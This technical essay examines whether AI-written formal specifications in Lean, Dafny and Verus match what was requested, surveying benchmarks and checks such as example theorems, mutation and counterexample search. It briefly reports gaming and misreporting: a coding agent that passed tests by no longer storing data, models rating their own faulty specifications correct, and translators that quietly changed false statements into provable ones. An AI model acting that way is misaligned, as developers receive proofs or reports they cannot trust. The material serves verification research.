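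A theorem is also vacuous if it assumes its own conclusion. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of translation into Lean, lists a statement meant to show, among other things, that certain concatenations are defined. The statement already assumes this, so that part is trivial.

### True theorems that are too weak

Assumptions that make sense don't guarantee a useful conclusion. Suppose a bank wants to make sure that a withdrawal never leaves an account below zero:

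```lean
theorem never_negative (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof takes one step because natural numbers are never negative. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the theorem still holds when a customer with a balance of 3 withdraws 5. The bank needed a rule that allows a withdrawal only if `amount ≤ balance`.

*Sage* (2026) gives an even emptier example from mathematics. A translator that doesn't have the answer to "is there an integer with property P?" might write the theorem "there is such an integer, or there isn't". Lean can prove this immediately for any P by the law of excluded middle, but the proof doesn't show which half is true. A requirement that every login attempt either succeed or not succeed would be just as useless.

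Sometimes a translation is too weak because it omits part of the request. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that requires proving an inequality and identifying when its two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality.

Weak statements are a bigger danger in software than in mathematics, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Formalizing mathematics usually starts from a theorem that someone has already stated, while a software specification has to describe the behaviour of a whole program. A requirement is easy to leave out, and the verifier will still accept the result.

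### What lean-zip's main theorem allows

The Lean version of zlib that Claude wrote, called lean-zip, shows how much a valuable theorem can leave open. Two functions that only copy their input satisfy a simplified version of its main theorem, that decompression undoes compression:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray :=
  data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) (limit : Nat) :
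    Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (h : data.size ≤ limit) :
    decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data := rfl
```

An `Except` value is either a result or an error, and `.ok data` means success. The whole proof is `rfl`, which works because both sides of the equation compute to the same value.

Nobody would ship these functions, but the theorem also allows less obvious mistakes. It covers `decompress` only on data that came from `compress`, so the decompressor could fail on every file made by another program. The compressor could also write files that no other program can read. If both implement the zlib format incorrectly in the same way, their mistakes cancel out and the theorem still holds.

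lean-zip has other checks that make such mistakes much less likely. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, as *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* reports. Any test that decompresses a file made by the original zlib would expose functions that only copy their input.

*Why Lean?* (2026) also describes theorems about parts of the library. The format uses Huffman codes, which are shorter for common symbols. One theorem shows that no code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can always tell where each code ends. Another connects the fast bit reader, which tracks its position in an array of bytes, to a plain list of bits. This would catch off-by-one errors, which are common in such code.

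The checksum theorems are weaker. They prove that the checksum of two joined pieces of data can be computed from the checksum of the first piece and the contents of the second. That equation is useful in larger proofs, but it would also hold for a checksum that was always zero. The project also tests the library on deliberately damaged archives, and the number of these files grew from 12 to 47 as work on the proofs revealed new edge cases.

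A stronger approach is to formalise the file format itself. In *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, Senjak and Hofmann (2016) used the theorem prover now called Rocq to formalise DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib uses, and to verify an implementation. In a later thesis, Senjak (2018) also proves that compression and decompression are inverses, but calls the well-tested formal version of the standard the main contribution. A formal standard determines what a decompressor must do with files from other programs, so matching mistakes in the compressor and decompressor no longer cancel out. Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950 has the same advantage.

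### Requirements that specifications often omit

Even a faithful specification can miss something important, because a set of input-output pairs doesn't include everything people care about, such as speed.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for another format, Zstandard, written in Lean. It uses a table of states. Each state gives a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a starting number to add to those bits to find the next state. The blogger had language models prove four facts about every table the program builds:

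- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
- Every step leads to a state that exists.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there.

The specification is detailed, and the blogger also tested the table-building code on the three sample tables in the Zstandard standard. But the decompressor runs ten times slower than the usual command-line tool. That hardly matters for a program written to learn Lean. However, the theorem doesn't cover speed, so it would still be true if the program were a thousand times slower.

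A definition can easily leave out memory use too. Lorica notes that in the benchmark where lean-zip was faster than a Rust library, it also used more memory. The project's documentation, kim-em's *lean-zip*, warned that its streaming functions had no built-in limit on output size. A small malicious file can expand until it fills the machine's memory, so programs that handle untrusted files would have to count the output themselves.

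Durability means that saved data survives a crash. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. It passed all the tests. An obvious theorem would have missed the problem as well, as this small model of a database shows:

```lean
structure Store where
  memory : Nat → Option Nat
  disk : Nat → Option Nat

def lookup (s : Store) (k : Nat) : Option Nat := s.memory k

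def crash (s : Store) : Store := ⟨s.disk, s.disk⟩
```

Suppose `save s k v` stores the value v under the key k. The natural requirement is `lookup (save s k v) k = some v`, which means that looking up k right after the save returns v. A `save` that writes only to memory satisfies this. The function `crash` models a restart, which replaces the contents of memory with whatever is on disk. The stronger requirement `lookup (crash (save s k v)) k = some v` rules out a `save` that never writes to disk. To state it, the developer has to think of crashes and include them in the model.

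Checking whether a program keeps a secret usually requires comparing several of its runs. A function that checks a password one character at a time, and stops at the first mistake, always gives the right answer. But it takes slightly longer when more characters are correct, so an attacker can work out the password character by character from the timing. To prevent this, a specification can require any two runs that differ only in the secret to take the same branches and access the same memory locations. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* acknowledges that proving such properties requires specialised languages within the prover for reasoning about timing and memory layout.

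Specifications also tend to focus on cases where nothing goes wrong. lean-zip's main theorem doesn't cover the decompression of damaged files. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that Claude ran 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million executions, they found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. But a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program if its stated compressed size was several exabytes, because the archive reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

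The project had no theorems about its archive reader, so this crash didn't contradict any proof. The fuzzers also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. A better specification of lean-zip wouldn't have prevented the overflow, because Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works.

Other failures happen only when something else acts while the program is running. lean-zip's documentation also described a weakness in unpacking archives. The program created a folder and then wrote files into it, and between the two steps an attacker on the same machine could replace the folder with a link to somewhere else. A specification that treats unpacking as a function from an archive to a set of files can't represent this attack, because it doesn't model the attacker or the time between the steps.

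### Requirements with several honest readings

In the cases so far, the author knew what the program should do but didn't write it down correctly. Sometimes the request has more than one reasonable meaning. For example, someone might ask an agent to "remove 3 from the list" when the list is 3, 5, 3. In Lean, `xs.erase 3` removes the first 3 and leaves 5, 3. The expression `xs.filter (· ≠ 3)` removes every 3 and leaves only 5. Either is a sensible specification, and an agent could write and verify a correct program for each. Both give the same result on lists without repeated numbers, so a developer who tried only such lists wouldn't notice which one the agent had chosen.

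*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) treats this ambiguity as a central difficulty in turning English descriptions of Java collections into formal conditions. Carefully written documents can be ambiguous too. Senjak and Hofmann found unclear points in the DEFLATE standard, including in its description of the codes, although the format was already in wide use. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, by a programmer who wrote a decompressor from the standard alone, describes cases that the standard leaves open. A formal version has to settle each of these cases, and an agent writing it may do so without telling anyone.

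Readers can also disagree about why a condition is there. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* treats the one-gibibyte limit in lean-zip's original theorem as a by-product of the proof, while *Why Lean?* describes it as a deliberate defence against files that expand to an enormous size. Anyone deciding whether to keep the limit needs to know which account is right, and the Lean code doesn't show that.

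The request may also be clear but wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. With u = y − 2x, the solutions satisfy u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ for whole numbers n, but the problem swaps u and x, so a faithful translation of it would be a false theorem. For n = 1, the correct formula gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides of the equation equal 16. The swapped formula gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

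In mathematics, someone trying to prove a theorem is likely to discover a mistake in its definitions. A software requirement isn't true or false in the way a theorem is. If a document gives the wrong tax rate, an agent can write a program that uses that rate and prove that the program applies it correctly.

### Why a proof checker can't find these mistakes

A proof checker receives only a statement and a proof, so it can't check whether the statement matches what the developer wanted. Suppose one developer wants to remove the first occurrence of 3 from a list and another wants to remove every occurrence. An agent gives both of them the same file, which contains a valid proof and a specification based on `erase`, a function that removes only the first occurrence. The checker accepts the file in both cases, even though the specification is wrong for the second developer.

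A more reliable proof checker doesn't stop a valid definition from stating the wrong requirement. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under close human supervision. Consistent here means that everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A Rust version, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. Developers can now use a single command to check a proof with these two kernels, the official one and two others.

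This protects strongly against bugs in any one kernel. But all five kernels should accept a correct proof of Kimina's theorem about 3^x = 5, because that theorem is true. The mistake is in the choice of theorem, which a kernel does not check.

 

Other tools can find some warning signs without any information about what the author wanted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for contradictory assumptions and for counterexamples, and a kernel can then check the result. Even a proven contradiction isn't always a mistake. A mathematician who wants to show that √2 is irrational may first prove a lemma that assumes √2 = a/b for whole numbers a and b. The purpose of the lemma is to show that no such numbers exist. A tool can detect that the assumptions never hold, but someone still has to decide whether that was intended.

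Fedorin argues that for most software, whether a specification fits its purpose depends on facts outside the program, such as what a bank's customers are entitled to or what a tax law requires. A better programming language can help people state those facts precisely, but they have to find them out some other way.

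## How often AI-written specifications match the request

The measured rate at which AI-written specifications match the request depends heavily on how researchers check them. No check covers everything the author wanted, because nobody has a complete list of the correct outputs for every input, which would itself be a formal specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Lean specifications for 161 short programming exercises. Claude could prove 37 percent of them equivalent to an expert's version, but when it compared the two versions and judged whether its own was a valid reading of the exercise, it accepted 91 percent.

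### What each yardstick misses

| Yardstick | What a good result shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The prover or verifier can read the specification | Any mistake in meaning |
| Similarity to an expert's version | The two use similar words or structure | Small differences that change the meaning |
| Proof of equivalence to an expert's version | The two mean the same thing | Mistakes in the expert's version, and other valid readings |
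| Executable tests | The specification gives the right verdict on the chosen cases | Every other case |
| A model as judge | The model found nothing wrong | Mistakes that the model overlooks |

Compiling a specification is the easiest way to test it, but also the least informative. The 161 exercises come from CLEVER, a benchmark by Thakur and colleagues that includes an expert's specification for each. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Beyond Type-checking* that all these specifications compile, but Sosso and colleagues found that about half are arguably wrong.

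Nair and colleagues also measured how closely specifications written by GPT-5.6 Sol resemble the experts' versions. One exercise involves the integer square root of N, the integer r with r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The model wrote the same two conditions as the expert, and Lean confirmed that the two specifications are equivalent. They still scored only 0.44 out of 1 on a measure that compares their structure.

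The opposite problem is a small slip that changes the meaning. For the area of a triangle with base a and height h, the expert's version in CLEVER contains this condition:

```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 * result / a = h)
```

Lean groups `∧` more tightly than `→`, so everything after the first arrow applies only when the base, a, is 0. The condition seems to cover other bases too, but if the base is 2 and the height is 3, it accepts an area of 999. Brackets around `a = 0 → result = 0` would fix this.

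Two specifications agree if they can be proved equivalent, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that they differ. For an exercise about adding two numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol required the result to be x + y, while the expert required result − x − y to be 0. The automatic search found no proof that these are equivalent.

Tests can check a specification without an expert's version, but they must include wrong outputs as well as right ones, because a specification that accepts everything passes any test made only of right outputs. They must also check the precondition separately. Nair and colleagues built a specification that accepted every correct output in its tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded all the inputs that the program had to handle, so it required nothing of the program on those inputs.

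The testing software can fail too. In the same study, specifications did not pass in 469 cases, and 357 of these involved errors in the testing software. In the other 112, there wasn't enough evidence to confirm a real mistake.

A computer often can't run a specification written in a theorem prover, so every test needs a proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested specifications this way in Rocq on 164 programming exercises. Scores ranged from 1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These scores depend heavily on skill at writing proofs. When Gemini wrote the proofs, even the experts' specifications passed all the tests of correct outputs for only 30 percent of the exercises. Each exercise has about 750 such tests on average, and a single missing proof means failure. The newest of these models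 date from late 2025, and agents have become much better at proofs since then.

A language model can judge any specification it can read, without an expert's version or a set of tests. But it can overlook a mistake or reject a correct specification because it looks unusual, and later experiments found both kinds of error.

### Tests made from competitors' attacks

Agarwal and colleagues designed Verus-SpecGym to avoid both judges and expert versions. It has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each task, an agent reads the English problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, the verifier for Rust. The agent can run Verus as it works and sees three sample tests, all of which the specification should accept. A larger hidden set of tests decides the score.

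A Verus specification is a logical statement for a solver and normally can't be run. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles some specifications into ordinary Rust functions that return true or false. For each test, their system first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If Verus can't prove either, the system runs the compiled function. The function checks values one by one, so phrases such as "for all" and "there exists" must range over a limited set of values.

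Many of the hidden tests come from attacks on Codeforces, where competitors can submit inputs designed to break another competitor's solution after it has passed the official tests. For example, an attacker might run the careless binary search on the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 to find the first 20, and it would return index 2 instead of 1. That attack supplies two tests, because the precondition has to accept the input and the postcondition has to reject the output 2. If the attacker submits an unsorted list and the site refuses it, that list also becomes a test, and the precondition has to reject it. On average, each task has 158 tests of what the specification must accept and 76 of what it must reject.

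A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test:

| Model | Passed every test | Passed every test of what to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 19 points higher without the tests of what a specification should reject, because some specifications that accept invalid inputs or wrong outputs would have passed.

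All six models date from the first half of 2026 and have newer successors, so the table is not a guide to what agents can do now. Each agent also had only $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table failed many tests because their specifications didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect their ability to write valid Verus code.

The agents often understood the problem and still specified it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that, of 187 problems GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly, the model wrote a correct Python program for 153. Some wrong specifications left out a guarantee about the input, and others accepted wrong answers, such as a pair of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for pairs without one. In one task, Gemini wrote such a complicated postcondition that it rejected valid answers, while Claude succeeded with a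 simpler one.

GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. Of 191 that compiled but failed a test, it marked 49 (26 percent) as correct. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing a specification is likely to misunderstand it again while judging, so a different model might have caught more of the failures.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a specification matches the request. Measured success fell as Agarwal and colleagues added tests, although each extra test made less difference than the one before. The source of the tasks is probably a bigger limitation, because few requests to a coding agent are as clear as competition problems. These problems state the allowed inputs and the required output precisely, and thousands of competitors have looked for loopholes in them.

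### An audit of experts' specifications

CLEVER scores a system by proof alone. The system writes a specification from an English description and must prove it equivalent to an expert's version. It then writes a program and must prove that the program satisfies the expert's version. In the original 2025 tests, no system completed all these steps on more than one of the 161 exercises.

Sosso and colleagues repeated the test with three newer agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 59 exercises, Codex with GPT-5.4 on 56, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 on 35. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the new agents also had better tools and at least an hour per attempt, compared with ten minutes in the original tests.

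On many of the remaining exercises, the agents reported that an equivalence proof was impossible because the expert's specification was wrong. Sosso and colleagues examined these reports and concluded that 80 of the 161 expert specifications are arguably faulty. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. The list of faults came from Claude's runs, but it is unlikely to be one model's mistake, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them independently found 77 of the 81 faulty entries (the 80, plus one that relies on a faulty helper function).

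More than half of the faults, 48 of the 80, are slips in writing Lean. Twelve are missing brackets, as in the triangle example. Another 15 use "and" where the author needed "if ... then", as in this pair:

```lean
∀ n : Int, 0 ≤ n ∧ output n = n * n
∀ n : Int, 0 ≤ n → output n = n * n
```

With `∧`, the line requires every integer to be non-negative, so no program can satisfy it, whereas with `→` it requires the right output whenever n is non-negative. In another 21 exercises, the expert's specification doesn't match the English description.

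People had written and reviewed these specifications with some care, but hardly anyone had used them. CLEVER came with complete correctness proofs for only four of the exercises. Trying to prove a program correct would have exposed the specifications that no program can satisfy.

Trying to write a program and prove that it meets the specification wouldn't have exposed all the faults, because Claude succeeded at this for 34 of the 81 faulty entries. It succeeded more often when the fault made the specification too weak, in 13 of 17 such cases, compared with 21 of the other 64. The agents found more of the faults by comparing two specifications written separately from the same description.

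The audit shows that a specification can be wrong even if one expert wrote it and another checked it, but it doesn't show that half of all expert specifications are wrong. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues asked agents to prove programs correct in CLEVER and in VERINA, another Lean benchmark. They found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries but only 6 of 189 in VERINA, counting mistakes in the programs as well as the specifications. Ho and colleagues' formalisations of cryptographic standards had also passed tests against official data, which is much stronger evidence than a short review.

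An equivalence test can also reject a good specification when the expert's is sound, because the description may leave a choice open and a match then depends partly on luck. For 13 exercises, Sosso and colleagues found nothing wrong with the expert's specification, but Claude had written a different one that fits the description equally well. Most such differences concern unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a negative number, or the order of a result. The researchers also asked Claude to write every reasonable version for 105 exercises where it hadn't yet matched the expert's specification. It wrote 290 specifications, and only 15 of them, covering 11 exercises, were equivalent to the expert's.

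An equivalence proof can succeed without showing that the two specifications have the same requirements. CLEVER's theorem states that a program satisfies one specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the other on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either specification, the theorem is true even if their requirements differ. Two of Claude's successful proofs involved specifications that no program can satisfy.

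The agents' specifications had few of the Lean mistakes that the experts made. Claude's faulty specifications usually lacked a requirement. Claude found 10 of its 161 specifications faulty with a simple prompt, and 2 with a prompt that added guidelines, examples and test cases. These figures rely mostly on Claude's judgement of its own work, though Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments and found them reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on Verus-SpecGym, scoring 51 percent. The problems there are harder, and a specification fails if it gets a single test wrong.

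### When the program already exists

Sometimes a developer wants a specification to check whether a finished program is right, and the agent writing it has both the request and the program. Seeing the program helps the agent supply details that a proof needs, such as how the loops work, but the agent may also copy a bug from the program into the specification.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI-written specifications match the request, using 1,403 C programs from programming competitions, 903 of which give wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro received each request with its program and wrote a specification in ACSL, a language for stating conditions on C code. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. A wrong program should fail this check if the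 specification is faithful to the request.

Each model wrote a specification that matched the request for about a quarter of the wrong programs. For GPT-5.5, the results were:

| Specification by GPT-5.5 | Programs |
|---|---|
| Matched the request | 235 |
| Rejected the program but didn't match the request | 156 |
| Copied the program's mistake | 27 |
| Too weak to expose the mistake | 6 |
| Automatic tests couldn't classify it | 303 |
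| Invalid syntax | 176 |

The score of 26 percent is therefore a minimum. If every unclassified specification were right, the score would be 60 percent. People checked a sample of 50 specifications by hand and judged 15 correct, while the automatic tests had found only 7. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, so current agents with reasoning and tools may do considerably better.

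Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass, about 7 percent of all attempts. Of these, 111 repeated the program's mistake and 74 were too weak. Both kinds of error are rarer than the other failures but more dangerous, because the developer gets a proof that a broken program is correct.

Having the model work out the conditions from the request before it is given the code barely helped alone, raising the number of matching specifications from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Adding rounds of repair, in which the model received the verifier's response, raised it to 799. But GPT-5.5's specifications were best after one round and then got worse. When verification fails, either the specification or the program may be wrong, so the model may change a specification that was right.

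Verification is a poor measure of faithfulness even when the program is correct. On the 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed more often when the models were given only the code (23 percent) than when they were also given the request (18 percent). One program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When the request was included, it described how the pattern grows at each step, as the request does. This specification is closer to the request, but it counts as a failure because Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula follows from it.

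### Translating mathematics

Several of the most detailed studies concern mathematics, where a model translates an existing statement into Lean.

*Beyond Compilation* uses 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation is accepted if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10. On a sample of 59, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 92 percent of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other 76 to 91 percent of the time, so the human judgments are also an imperfect standard.

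An agent that ran GPT-5.2 with search, a drafting tool and Lean's error messages produced translations that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements, but the rule accepted translations for only 57.7 percent. The human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the rule, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. For example, one statement was that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so a set that contains only the zero matrix satisfies the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

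Lean's error messages were the most useful tool, but they also led to most of these mistakes. When GPT-5.2 worked without tools, 54 translations compiled and the rule accepted 45 of them. With error messages, 203 compiled and the rule accepted 127, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. An agent can remove an error message by changing what the statement means. Among runs with error messages, the rule accepted 83 percent of translations that took one or two steps but only 12 percent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements also take more steps, so the editing may not be the cause, but a high step count is still a good reason to read a translation more carefully.

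All of these statements were supposed to be true, but FaithformBench also tests false ones. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false. A system translates both versions, and a separate prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the translations are faithful, the original should be provable and the altered version refutable. The test can't detect a translation that changes the meaning but keeps the truth value, so it gives only a minimum for the number of unfaithful translations.

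Four small models trained specifically for translation often turned false steps into true theorems, as Kimina did with 3^x = 5. Goedel, which handled the correct steps best, also did this most on three of the four problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training a model to produce provable statements. The general-purpose models GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. The same behavior would be harmful in software, because an agent that quietly corrects a mistaken request does not tell the developer about the mistake.

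Newer models translate mathematics much better. *Beyond Compilation* also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. About 95 percent of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted each model's translations for 83 percent of the statements. Under the same conditions, it had accepted its own translations for 21 percent.

Even 83 percent is probably too low. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and classified only 4 as translation errors. They attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge, faulty statements in the benchmark, or both. Claude was partly reviewing its own work, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer. Lean proved that the two translations in each of nine pairs were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded them differently. Nobody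 reviewed the accepted translations, so the true error rate is unknown. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

A judge that was useful for checking older models' translations can become much less useful as models improve and make fewer mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good translations and accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 300 out of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79 percent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so 8 percent of its rejections are correct. A developer who used the same judge on software specifications, few of which were bad, would spend most of the review time on false alarms and still miss one bad specification in ten.

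## Checking a specification against intent and keeping it current

Researchers who evaluate AI-written specifications can usually compare them with an expert's version or a large set of tests. A developer starting a new program has neither, but can usually supply a few examples and recognise a wrong answer. Six kinds of check use that knowledge. Each finds mistakes that the others miss, and several work before anyone has written the program.

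### Turning examples into small theorems

If a developer knows some correct answers, an agent can turn each one into a theorem about the specification. *FormalizeWithTest*, a small open-source project, illustrates this with a function that adds two integers. Slightly tidied, its example looks like this:

```lean
def add_prop (a b out : Int) : Prop := a + b = out

theorem prop_true : add_prop 2 3 5 := by simp [add_prop]
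```

The definition is the specification, and the theorem comes from the known answer 2 + 3 = 5. The software tries to prove either the theorem or its negation. A proof of the negation would show that the specification rejects a correct answer. The developer can run this check before there is a program that adds numbers.

In a trial on 30 easy competition problems, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 17 specifications without syntax errors. Automatic tactics proved every example for ten of them, refuted one specification, and couldn't settle the other six. A specification with an unsettled example may still be correct, and today's agents could probably write most of the missing proofs.

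The project is too optimistic in treating a specification that passes every example as very likely faithful, because its examples contain only correct answers. For addition, the specification `a ≤ out` is much too weak, but it passes the example 2 + 3 = 5. Lahiri therefore recommends also changing each example's output and checking that the specification rejects the result. The weak specification fails this test because it accepts 6 as the sum of 2 and 3.

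GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements two arrays share. It required everything in the result to be in both arrays, but didn't require every shared element to be in the result. If the right answer was 2 and 3, it also accepted an empty list. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but testing it with changed outputs exposed the fault. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, used small tests of this general kind to find and automatically fix gaps in AutoCLRS, an agent-written formalisation of a well-known algorithms textbook.

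Examples reveal only mistakes that affect the chosen cases. If none of them includes a list with repeated numbers, they won't show whether a search specification requires the leftmost position of a number or accepts any position.

### Searching for counterexamples

A developer can also state a general property that ought to follow from the definitions and let a tool look for a case where it fails. *Formal*, an open-source checker that uses Lean, does this with the Plausible library. One demonstration tests the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, and the tool finds the counterexample [0, 1], whose reverse is [1, 0].

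For a state machine, the tool explores every reachable state up to a certain depth and reports a shortest sequence of steps that breaks the property. In a faulty circular buffer, three `put` steps in a row break a limit of 2. The tool can also refute claims that something eventually happens, as in another demonstration where a counter can go up or reset to zero. The claim that a positive counter always returns to zero is false, because the counter could keep going up without ever resetting. The claim becomes true if the developer adds the assumption that resets keep happening.

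When a search finds a counterexample, the property and the definitions disagree, and someone has to decide which is wrong. A search can't detect that a true statement is too weak. For example, it would find no counterexample to the bank theorem `never_negative`, which held even when a customer withdrew too much. A search can also miss a rare counterexample.

### Showing that the assumptions can hold

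A theorem with impossible assumptions has no counterexamples. A developer can rule out impossible assumptions by proving that some input satisfies them. For Kimina's theorem about 3^x = 5, that would require a natural number x that makes the equation true, and there isn't one.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) checks automatically for contradictory assumptions by adding the line `assert false` at the end of the code being verified. Dafny should reject this line, because consistent assumptions can't prove a false statement. If Dafny accepts it, the assumptions contradict each other. But a rejection doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, because the solver can fail to find a contradiction. A concrete input that satisfies the assumptions is better evidence of consistency.

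It has to be an ordinary input, though, because even the faulty search specification that compared each element with itself accepts the empty list. A list like the ones the program will receive is a better test:

```lean
example : ([1, 3, 3, 7] : List Nat).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  decide
```

An `example` in Lean is an unnamed theorem. This one shows that the correct precondition accepts the list. The same test fails for the faulty precondition, and for one that requires a strictly increasing list, because 3 appears twice. It wouldn't catch a precondition that rejected lists with more than a thousand elements, and it doesn't test the postcondition.

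### Breaking the program on purpose

A useful specification should reject a broken program. Silva and colleagues recount how earlier researchers tested this on IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. The earlier researchers made a small change that stopped the system from filtering out duplicate requests, and it still verified because its specification did not require it to carry out each request only once.

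*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) automatically makes small changes to a Dafny program, such as swapping `<` for `<=` or deleting a statement, and runs the verifier on each altered version. If an altered version still verifies, the specification may have a gap. For example, in a program that finds shared elements, deleting the `if` block that collects them makes the result always empty, but Dafny still accepts the program.

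A surviving version can also be a false alarm, since some changes don't affect what a program does. Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 real-world programs and examined 284 of the surviving versions by hand. They found five weak specifications, about one for every 57 versions they examined.

DafnyCert avoids these false alarms by also running the original and altered programs on the same inputs. It reports a specification as weak only if both programs verify and their outputs differ. In one example, a method should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its specification required only a result of at least zero. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with one that always returns 0. Dafny accepts both versions, but for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

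The tool can also prove the opposite, that a specification allows only one output for each input. It calls such a specification strong. For leftmost search, the corresponding theorem in Lean would be:

```lean
theorem one_answer (k : Nat) (xs : List Nat) (a b : Option Nat)
    (ha : IsFirstIndex k xs a) (hb : IsFirstIndex k xs b) :
    a = b := by
  sorry
```

`IsFirstIndex` allows at most one correct answer for each input. If it accepted any position of k, 0 and 1 would both be correct for k = 3 and the list 3, 3.

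Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and DafnyCert settled 91 percent of them automatically. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak. This share is inflated because, for one benchmark, a language model was asked to write both a deliberately weak and a strong specification of each problem. But in that benchmark's single-method files, 70 percent of the specifications labelled strong were also weak, because they allowed more than one output.

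A strong specification, one that allows only one answer for each input, can still be wrong. Suppose the task is to find the first position of k in a list. A specification that required the last position would pass a check for strength. So would one that accepted any position of k but had a precondition that the list is strictly increasing, because k could then appear only once. A weaker specification may be right if the task allows several answers.

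IronSpec, an older tool, changes the specification instead. It makes a requirement stricter and reruns the verifier. If the program still verifies, the original requirement was looser than necessary. According to Amaral and colleagues, this found two faults in 14 methods.

### Tracing each clause to a requirement

When a check fails, an agent that rewrites the whole specification may break a part that was right. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system meant to prevent this by recording which requirements each test checks.

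A language model first splits the request into single requirements. If the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, one requirement might be that the list isn't empty, and others might cover frequency and ties. The model writes tests for each requirement, including tests with invalid inputs and wrong outputs. It then writes a Lean specification with a separate clause for each requirement, and Lean tries to prove or refute each test. If Lean can't do either, a language model judges that test.

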